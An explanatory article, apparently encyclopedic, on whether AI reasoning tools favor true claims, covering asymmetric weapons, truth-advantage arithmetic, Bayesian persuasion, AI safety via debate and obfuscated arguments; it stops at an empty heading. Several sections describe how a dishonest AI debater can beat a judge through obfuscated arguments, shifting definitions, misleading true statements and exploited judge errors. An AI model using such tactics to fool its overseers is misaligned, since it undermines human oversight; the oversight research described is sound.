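# Do AI reasoning tools favor truth over falsehood?

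## What it means for a reasoning tool to favor truth

A reasoning tool is any procedure or software that people use to decide what to believe or to persuade others. Examples include structured debate, fact-checking, tracing a claim to its source and scoring forecasts, and AI systems can now take part in all of these. An *asymmetric tool* helps someone arguing for a true claim more than someone arguing for a false one, while a *symmetric tool* helps both equally. The difference matters because honest and dishonest people can usually get the same tools. If a tool is asymmetric enough, giving it to everyone should make beliefs more accurate, even though some people will use it to mislead. If it is symmetric, the outcome depends on who uses it more.

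The distinction comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The essay answers two writers who had concluded that facts and logic do little to change political minds, and who recommended engaging documentaries, stories and emotional appeals instead. Alexander granted that such methods persuade almost anybody, but objected that almost anybody can use them. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He expected both films to convince viewers if the filmmakers were equally good, whatever the facts.

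Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of those who are right. They can present better evidence and cite more experts, and logic done properly can only prove things that are true. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well whoever uses it. Antifascists would probably win a fight against fascists because they outnumber them, but Alexander answered that they do so because people had already rejected fascism on the merits, so any apparent advantage of violence comes from argument. He also considered rhetoric symmetric, since Martin Luther King and Hitler both used it with great success. A side that relies on symmetric weapons will win only by coincidence, about half the time.

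Alexander claimed this advantage for debate only "in ideal conditions", where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he added that such conditions may never occur in real life. Even his minimum standards are demanding. Two people with opposing views must choose to talk to each other, in a spirit of mutual respect, without an audience keeping score, and they must agree on what they are debating and stick to it. He thought that hardly any political argument during the 2016 US election had met these standards, and he conceded that debate of this kind is slow and hard to scale up. His claim leaves open how much of the advantage remains when people argue under worse conditions. Later writers have also doubted that the advantage always goes to the right side. *Asymmetric Weapons*, a wiki entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, cites Davis Kingsley's warning that a weapon can also favor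 the bad side.

Alexander's wording doesn't distinguish being good from being right. Researchers can check whether a claim is true far more easily than whether its supporters are good people, so everything below concerns only truth.

Lukas Finnveden applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI might change the ways a society finds and spreads knowledge. One quantity he wanted developers to care about is "asymmetric persuasion", an AI's ability to persuade people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything. He wanted the first ability to be high relative to the second because people are typically better off believing true things than false ones. An AI that becomes twice as convincing on every subject, whether it is right or wrong, does not improve by this measure.

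Finnveden also argued that developers might neglect truth-favoring persuasion because it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. A company that trains on what it can easily measure will tend to get an AI that is persuasive whether or not its claims are true. In an earlier essay, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), he worried that very persuasive AI might make people's beliefs depend less on what is true and more on what the AI's controllers want them to believe. One remedy he suggested was to train AI systems to recognize and point out symmetric arguments, which persuade equally well for true and false conclusions.

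### Putting the claim into numbers

Suppose people rate how strongly they believe a claim from 0 to 100, before and after a tool has argued with them about it. Let *a* be the average shift toward the truth when the tool argues for a true claim, and *b* the average shift away from the truth when it argues for a false one. Arguing against a false claim counts as arguing for a true one, namely that the claim is false. Let *q* be the share of the tool's use that is on the true side. Then:

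- truth advantage = *a* − *b*
- net effect on beliefs = *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*
- break-even share = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a fraction *q* of uses moves people toward the truth by *a* points, and the rest move them away from it by *b* points. The net effect is the average over all uses, *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*. The break-even share is the value of *q* that makes this average zero, which is *b*/(*a* + *b*).

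An invented tool with *a* = *b* = 12 has a truth advantage of zero, so it is symmetric. If 70% of its use is on the true side, the net effect is 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 12 = +4.8 points. A symmetric tool can still do good, as long as people use it mostly for true claims. If *a* is still 12 but *b* is only 5, the break-even share falls from 50% to 5/17, or about 29%, so the tool improves beliefs on balance even if seven in ten uses are on the false side. The table compares these two tools with two more invented ones.

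| Tool | Break-even share | Net effect at *q* = 0.3 | at *q* = 0.5 | at *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 12, *b* = 12 | 50% | −4.8 | 0 | +4.8 |
| *a* = 24, *b* = 24 | 50% | −9.6 | 0 | +9.6 |
| *a* = 12, *b* = 5 | 29% | +0.1 | +3.5 | +6.9 |
| *a* = 5, *b* = 12 | 71% | −6.9 | −3.5 | −0.1 |

The net effect equals (*a* + *b*) × (*q* − break-even share). The sum *a* + *b* is the tool's total persuasive power, and it sets only the size of the effect. The effect is good when *q* is above the break-even share and bad when it is below. Doubling the power of a symmetric tool therefore doubles the benefit if people mostly argue for true things and doubles the damage if they mostly argue for false ones.

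Finnveden's comparison can also be written in terms of *a* and *b*. If persuading people "of anything" means an even mix of true and false claims, then his ratio is *a* divided by (*a* + *b*)/2, which equals 2 × (1 − the break-even share). The ratio is 1 for a symmetric tool and about 1.4 for the tool with *a* = 12 and *b* = 5.

Alexander's remark about winning by coincidence describes the middle column, where *q* = 0.5. When two opponents use a tool equally often on the same audience, half of its use is on the true side, so a symmetric tool achieves nothing on average. Anyone who defends a symmetric tool has to argue that *q* is higher than this because most users are honest and well informed. That may well be so, but *q* depends on who uses the tool. It can fall after release, when propagandists or fraudsters discover the tool, without any change to the tool itself. The shifts *a* and *b*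 depend more on the tool, though they also vary with the audience and the subject.

The formulas also give every use the same weight, although a false belief about a drug dose can do far more harm than one about a film star. They apply only to claims whose truth somebody can establish, which rules out many of the questions that people argue about most. Researchers can also measure a shift in more than one way. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, recorded both how far people's confidence moved and whether they chose the answer the AI had argued for. A tool could show a truth advantage on one measure and none on the other.

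*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives plausible reasons for expecting *a* to be larger than *b*, equal to it, or smaller. It could be larger because people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and a true claim usually has more and better evidence behind it. The two could be about equal if arguments don't need evidence to be compelling, since the same techniques might then work for any claim. And *a* could be smaller because an AI that ignores the truth is free to invent the most convincing case possible. In the paper's first experiment, *a* was 12.1 points and *b* was 13.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence of a truth advantage.

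### Judges, debate and consultancy

Most of the AI systems in this research are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe them as machine learning models that learn to predict patterns in how people use language, often by training on hundreds of billions of words or more. Such a model can write a fluent case for either side of a question, so it is easy to test how well the same model argues for true and false claims.

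Two experimental set-ups recur. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a *judge*, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, follows the exchange and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for an answer the experimenters have assigned, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI before deciding. Consultancy is the comparison condition, so if judges do better after a debate, having an opponent present has probably helped them.

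Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran both. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The two wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, because previous work had suggested that judges favor whoever speaks second. This is quite different from debate as Alexander meant it, because the debaters do not choose their sides or hope to learn anything, and they argue before an audience whose only job is to pick a winner. If debate between AI systems favors truth, it has to do so without the goodwill Alexander thought necessary.

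Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The large difference is in *q*. Experimenters commonly give the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which fixes *q* at 0.5, whereas a chatbot that answers nine questions in ten correctly has a *q* of 0.9. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues (2024) caution in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat. An even split is still the right choice for measuring a truth advantage. A symmetric tool has no net effect at *q* = 0.5, so any average movement toward the truth must come from *a* being larger than *b*.

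### Accuracy gain and discernment

*Accuracy gain* is easy to confuse with truth advantage. It is how much more often people are right with a tool than without it. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people without expertise in the subject chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate and chose again. They were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a gain of about 16 percentage points. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

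Most users want a tool to make them more accurate, but an accuracy gain does not by itself show that the tool is asymmetric. A chatbot with *a* = *b* that argues for the right answer nine times in ten can raise accuracy a great deal, but only while it keeps arguing for the right answer. The gain also depends on where people start. Judges in the debate condition began below 50%, so they would have improved by almost nine points by tossing a coin, and only the part of the result above 50% can clearly be credited to the arguments. Accuracy also changes only when someone switches answers. A person whose belief in a true claim rises from 20 to 40 still counts as wrong, while a smaller move from 45 to 55 counts as a full correction.

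*Discernment* is the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. DeVerna and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, calculate it as the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Other researchers subtract average ratings instead of shares. Discernment describes people's beliefs rather than a tool, but it has a simple relation to a tool's truth advantage. If a tool argues once for every claim in a collection, belief in the true claims rises by *a* and belief in the false ones by *b*, so discernment changes by *a* − *b*. If the tool instead argues *against* every claim, belief in the false ones falls by *a* and belief in the true ones by *b*, so discernment again changes by *a* − *b*.

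Tools that teach people to be careful risk arguing against true and false claims alike. Suppose a warning about misinformation lowers average belief in false headlines from 40 to 30, and in true headlines from 70 to 60. A study of only the false headlines would show a success. But discernment, the gap between the two averages, is 30 points both before and after the warning, so people have become more doubtful without getting better at telling true from false. In the terms used above, the warning is a symmetric tool with *a* = *b* = 10, and it moves readers toward the truth only when the headline is false. If nine headlines in ten are true, *q* is 0.1 and the net effect is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 points.

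Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong realistic social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, then asked them to rate true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, almost all of these interventions lowered belief in both the false claims and the true ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were in similar directions but not statistically significant. A follow-up survey in the United States found that all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared after a week.

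It is unclear how common this side effect is. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) says that any intervention may cause some general skepticism about the news media, but that this skepticism may partly be an artifact of study design. It also cites a meta-analysis in which one type of intervention, warning people about manipulation techniques in advance, improved discernment overall.

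Another reason not to treat added doubt as harmless comes from *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than at recognizing true news as true. Because participants erred on the side of disbelief on average, Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to improve discernment by helping people accept true news than by helping them reject false news.

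## Theory: when truth should win an argument, and when it should not

A reasoning tool can favor truth only if something makes false claims harder to argue for than true ones. Computer scientists and economists have proposed several mechanisms that might do this, such as an opponent who exposes lies. Each proposal depends on assumptions about what the two sides can prove and how well the listener can judge arguments. Where those assumptions fail, a false claim can do as well as a true one, or better.

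### Checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on a similar idea. Each debater earns a reward only for winning. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, systems that learn to win will learn to be honest, because a liar will usually lose to an opponent who points out the lie. Irving et al. added that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

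They illustrated the game with a choice of vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge changes her mind at each step because each statement brings in a fact she had overlooked. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind. She hears only the line of argument the two sides chose, and nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather. That can be enough if both argue as well as possible, since a debater with a better reply would have used it. In the same way, someone who cannot judge a single move by a professional Go player can still see who wins the game.

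Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Computer scientists usually treat such programs as practical, because a program whose running time doubles with every added symbol soon becomes useless. Working alone, the judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence it can check, it can answer those in NP, which include sudokus of any size. If two AIs debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include whether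 the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

The proof works because a debate has the same form as a chain of alternating conditions:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

Here *q* is the question, *H* is the judge's verdict on the finished debate, and the *x*'s are the statements. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on, until the debate ends and the judge finds for her. Every problem in PSPACE can take this form, so the right answer always wins under perfect play.

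Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many of these are below 50. If she gives the true figure of 15, she is committed to 11 primes between 50 and 99, where there are really 10. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide that range. After at most seven divisions she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. The judge only has to add some small numbers and check whether one number is prime. If the range covered every number of up to 100 binary digits, about 10³⁰ of them, the debate would need only about 100 divisions.

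However, the theorem assumes that Bob knows which half contains the error and that an honest Alice would know the right total. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. Less capable debaters also face obfuscated arguments, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as long, complicated cases for a wrong answer that the honest side cannot rebut concisely. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only".

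They also tried debate on a simple task. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was an image-recognition program. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. From six randomly chosen pixels, the judge could name the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though a digit counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time. Both players also had to reveal real pixels, which made the task easier for the honest player than most arguments would be.

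### Evidence that nobody can fake

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) considered a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a tenant and a landlord disagree about whether the heating works. If it works, the landlord will produce the engineer's report, and if it doesn't, the tenant will produce a video of the cold radiators. The facts come out in either case because one side benefits from revealing them.

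Milgrom and Roberts found that a shrewd and well-informed decision-maker may not need to hear two sides. A used-car buyer who knows that the seller has the service history can assume the worst if the seller won't show it. When the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition does not generally bring out everything that matters. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can work even when the decision-maker has little or no prior knowledge or strategic skill. This is encouraging for debates with inexperienced judges, as long as the evidence is verifiable. A scientific reference given by an AI is verifiable only if the judge or the opponent can look it up, since the AI may have invented it.

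### Misleading a judge without lying

An advocate who is forbidden to lie or hide evidence can still choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can help the advocate. In its example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report all the results truthfully. The judge knows what he wants and exactly how he designed the investigation.

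Without any investigation, she acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. A perfect investigation would give the prosecutor 30 convictions per 100 defendants. He does best with an imperfect one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three-sevenths of the innocent ones:

| Per 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
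| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Chance of guilt | 50% | 0% | 30% |

When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30/60, just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor cannot get more convictions, because if the result pointed to guilt for 31 innocent people, the chance of guilt would be 30/61, or 49%, and the judge would acquit everyone. In general, if a share *p* of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least *t*, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can reach is *p*/*t*, provided that *p* is below *t*. A judge who required 90% would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, so a strict standard of proof removes most of the prosecutor's advantage.

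The judge's beliefs are correct throughout, but the investigation does not increase the number of correct verdicts. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is also right about 70 defendants, 30 guilty and 40 innocent.

The measures defined earlier give the same result. The prosecutor always argues for guilt, so the share of his use on the true side, *q*, is 0.3. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of guilty and innocent defendants whose verdicts he changes from acquittal to conviction. Then *a* is 100% and *b* is 3/7, or about 43%. The truth advantage is large, at 57 percentage points, but the net effect is zero because the break-even share, 43/143 or 30%, equals *q*. The prosecutor has made his evidence as unreliable as he can without the judge ignoring it. A tool's values of *a* and *b* can therefore depend on who uses it and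 why, and a test with neutral users may not reveal what a determined advocate could do.

A less careful judge would do worse. She might not ask how the prosecutor chose his tests, and he could also mislead her with statements that are each true, which is called *paltering*.

### What a rival changes

Now suppose that a defense lawyer can order tests too. The judge is about to convict 60 defendants, and the defense lawyer orders a test that proves one of them guilty. Of the remaining 59, 29 are guilty. That is 49%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor could answer with a test that clears one innocent person. That would leave 29 guilty defendants out of 58, and the judge would convict all 58. As long as the judge is unsure about anyone, one of the lawyers can gain by telling her more, so they have reason to keep ordering tests until she knows exactly who is guilty. She then convicts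 the 30 guilty defendants and acquits everyone else.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, proved a general version of this. In their model, the rivals choose their investigations at the same time, and an outcome is stable only if none of them would gain by revealing more. If the rivals want exactly opposite things, and their gains do not simply rise in proportion to the judge's belief, the judge learns the full truth. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reached a similar conclusion for rivals who can run independent tests. When there are only two possibilities, such as guilty and innocent, opposed rivals reveal everything unless what the judge learns makes no real difference to any of them.

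These results need strong assumptions. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, investigations cost nothing, every side can carry out any investigation it likes, and nobody has private information when choosing one. The judge can also take in unlimited information without effort, so nobody can bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica say their main results require all of these assumptions. Few real arguments come close to meeting them. A defendant may not be able to afford a second laboratory test, and a person who posts twenty false claims a day can overwhelm someone who needs an hour to check each one.

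Competition may even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies, each with a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either reveal which patients its drug works for or reveal nothing. Each sells to 34% of patients if both reveal and 25% if neither does. If only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because 80% of patients learn that the first drug won't work well for them and half of those buy the other one. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. If the two colluded, they would both reveal everything, because that gives them the highest combined sales, at 68% of patients.

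The problem disappears if each company can also publish the facts about its rival's drug, since each would gain by doing so. A debate should therefore let each side attack the other's claims as well as defend its own. When rivals can speak only about themselves, it may take a great many of them to bring out all the facts. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyzes rivals who each reveal information about their own proposal to win over the same person. They reveal more as their number grows, but reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many.

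Gentzkow and Kamenica warned that competition may fail to bring out more information when rivals take turns revealing it. Each may withhold a fact that helps them because mentioning it would provoke the other side into revealing something that hurts them more. Most debates between AI systems proceed in rounds, although a debater with a fixed number of turns to fill has less opportunity to stay silent.

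### Listeners who cannot grade arguments

The judges in the economists' models know exactly how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, but ordinary listeners have to estimate it from how convincing an argument sounds. If people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, as Costello and colleagues suggested they might, true claims should benefit.

How much listeners benefit from arguments depends on how often false claims get equally convincing ones. Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that advocates can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A listener who hears a convincing argument should then raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 80/(80 + 40), or 67%. If advocates can find a convincing argument for 80% of false claims too, the probability should stay at 50%. If they can find one for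 90% of false claims, the probability should fall to 80/(80 + 90), or 47%.

Costello and colleagues also noted that false claims might do better, because an AI that ignores the truth can invent its case. An invented story can be surprising, simple and flattering to the audience, while the truth may be dull or complicated. But this advantage comes from dishonesty, and people can also lie in support of true claims. If both sides lie freely, the tool may help true and false claims almost equally.

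In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an older essay that he republished two years after calling debate an asymmetric weapon, Alexander described being a listener who cannot tell true arguments from false ones. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books propose a drastically different ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, with the same result. This stopped when he read other eccentric historians, who all seemed to have proved their theories but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

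He argued that this is the right response for anyone to whom false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. Such a person, the middle case in the calculation above, learns nothing from how convincing an argument is and should keep the opinion they already had. He thought that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, it is a mistake to accept a conclusion just because they can't find a flaw in the argument for it. He made an exception for himself on most subjects, and distrusted his own judgment mainly where he knew little and the arguments were notoriously deceptive.

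This is consistent with Alexander's case for debate, which he had limited to ideal conditions. But it suggests that a very persuasive tool would not help many people much, even if everything it argued for were true. They would have no way of knowing that it was true, and a sensible policy of ignoring clever strangers would lead them to reject true conclusions as well as false ones. Alexander noted that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He also thought it would be bad for society if everybody followed this policy, because only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic and unquestioned belief is wrong.

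Argument can also favor the wrong side, as Davis Kingsley warned of weapons in general. A slow procedure favors people with free time, and a rule against showing emotion favors people who stay calm, though neither group is more likely to be right. Some true claims are hard to defend in words. An experienced nurse may correctly sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to say why, and lose the argument to a doctor who points to normal readings. Any procedure that rewards explicit reasons will tend to lead to the wrong answer in such cases, even when everyone is honest.

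### Four conditions for a truth advantage

The most basic condition for truth to win an argument is that someone can expose a false claim with much less effort than it would take to work out the whole question. Counting primes meets this condition because any wrong total can be traced to a mistake about a single number. A forecast about the next fifty years does not, because nobody can yet check the part on which the two sides disagree.

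There must also be an opponent who has access to the same evidence, is about as skilled and has as much time to speak. The opponent must want the opposite result and be free to attack the other side's claims. When a person asks a chatbot for advice, there is no such opponent unless they look for one.

The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument but must be able to grade single steps. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference that the judge can check. Judges may fail even at this. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind, particularly if the rebuttal rests on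 something that both debaters know and the judge rejects. They also noted that one exposed flaw should defeat an argument in their game, but a judge may still believe the argument because another part was emotionally convincing. And some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, so checking any one of them would not settle the debate.

Finally, the judge needs feedback on which verdicts were right. Systems that learn by winning debates will learn whatever wins, including ways to exploit a judge's mistakes, and nobody can detect this from the record of who won. With an independent test of accuracy, the organizers of a debate can give more weight to the better judges, as Irving and colleagues suggested, and identify subjects that no judge should be given. Alexander got a crude form of feedback when the theories he believed turned out to contradict one another. Feedback is easier to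 get in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within a day, than in a trial, where jurors may never find out whether the defendant was guilty.

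## Theory: arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Debate can settle how many primes are below 100 because Bob can count the primes in each half of the range and see where Alice's total is wrong. In other disputes, an expert may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument fails. A dishonest debater can then win with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can find.

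### Debates between people about physics

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates in which people played the part of the AI systems. In 2021, Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, that the debaters knew a good deal of physics, while the judges came from an online marketplace for small jobs and knew little. To become a judge, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

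Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate to stop several tactics that dishonest debaters used to win. Some debaters used a vague word and decided later what it meant, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which could not adapt its answers to what happened afterwards. When the debaters were human, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part took the place of the copy. Other debaters used true statements to imply something false, so the rules let the opponent challenge the implication. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string.

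The evidence for this is informal. Barnes and Christiano gave examples rather than success rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

### The same reply from both sides

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Nobody knows a practical way to find these primes, but a primality test can quickly show that a number has smaller prime factors without finding them. Suppose two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any smaller prime factors. Both have run the test, so both know that it does.

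The honest debater says the test found that RSA-2048 has factors. To support the test, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right when it gives this result. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

At least one of the dishonest claims must be wrong, but anyone who could reliably identify a wrong one could factor RSA-2048. The honest debater can only tell the judge that one of the claims is false, but not which one. The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and what follows from it.

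Dividing the claims further does not help. At each stage, one debater says a step is correct, and the other says it has a small chance of being wrong. The honest debater's steps are always correct and the dishonest debater's almost always are, so a judge who checks a few steps is unlikely to notice any difference.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. But in the physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

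The judge could not reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments were long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Many of these claims could each have ruined the conclusion if wrong. The two sides' largest disagreement over a single claim was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

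An honest expert could instead try to convince the judge that the other argument looks suspicious. But the expert's reason may be a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy. Barnes told Filan that debate is poor at drawing out such knowledge. If an AI trusts a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data, a judge can't confirm that it worked without going through the data.

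### How many steps the judge must check

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check 20 of them, chosen at random. If one step is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20/1,000, or 2%. If 10% of the steps are wrong, the chance that all 20 checked steps are correct is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the judge finds a flaw about 88% of the time.

| Steps | Wrong steps | Chance that 20 checks find a flaw | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
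|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 67% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% | 205 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 88% | 22 |

Suppose the judge accepts any argument that passes 20 checks. An honest debater with 1,000 correct steps always succeeds, and a dishonest one with a single wrong step among 1,000 succeeds 98% of the time. The truth advantage is only 2 percentage points and the break-even share is 98/198, or 49.5%, so debate is almost symmetric here. The judge could refuse to accept any argument this long, but she would then reject true conclusions along with false ones.

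A dishonest debater succeeds much less often if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion holds unless many steps fail. If the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, a dishonest debater succeeds at most 12% of the time, so the truth advantage is at least 88 points.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if random checking would find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument must be either small enough for the judge to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. A "small" argument could still be too long for a person to read, since an AI company could check far more steps during training. Even so, they believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being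 able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

### Why limited debaters lose the guarantee

Debaters with unlimited computing power never face this problem, because they could factor RSA-2048 and name the wrong claim. The proof that debate can settle any question in PSPACE assumes debaters like these. Irving and colleagues had hoped that real AI systems, though less powerful, might learn clever ways of thinking about a problem that would let them search an enormous argument and show the judge only the part that mattered. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic, since an AI that understands a subject well in its own way may not be able to find the part that matters in an argument with a different structure.

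They expressed the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with proofs of manageable length that a fast checker, which may use random numbers, can verify. Debate then adds little, because each side could write out its whole proof and have an AI trained to imitate a human checker check it.

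The protocols that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed in 2023 avoid obfuscated arguments in much the same way. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that people can judge, so Bob can check every step and show the judge one that is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an essay about this work, explains the drawback, which is that an AI may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly, while an argument that people can follow is too long for it to write.

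For instance, suppose that an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and that explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 simpler steps. The full explanation has a million steps. *Recursive debate*, in which the debaters expand only the part they disagree about, seems to need just 2,000. Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob points out the flawed step, and Alice explains only that one. But Alice can base her argument on steps that neither debater knows how to verify. Bob then can't tell which step is flawed, and he may have to go through all million simpler steps to find the mistake.

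The essay suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she relies on. He could multiply two large primes, keep them secret, and ask Alice to factor the product. If she fails, the judge has good reason to doubt her claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in a certain range. This works only for some kinds of problem, because Bob can't always construct one that is hard for Alice and has an answer he already knows.

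### Prover-estimator debate

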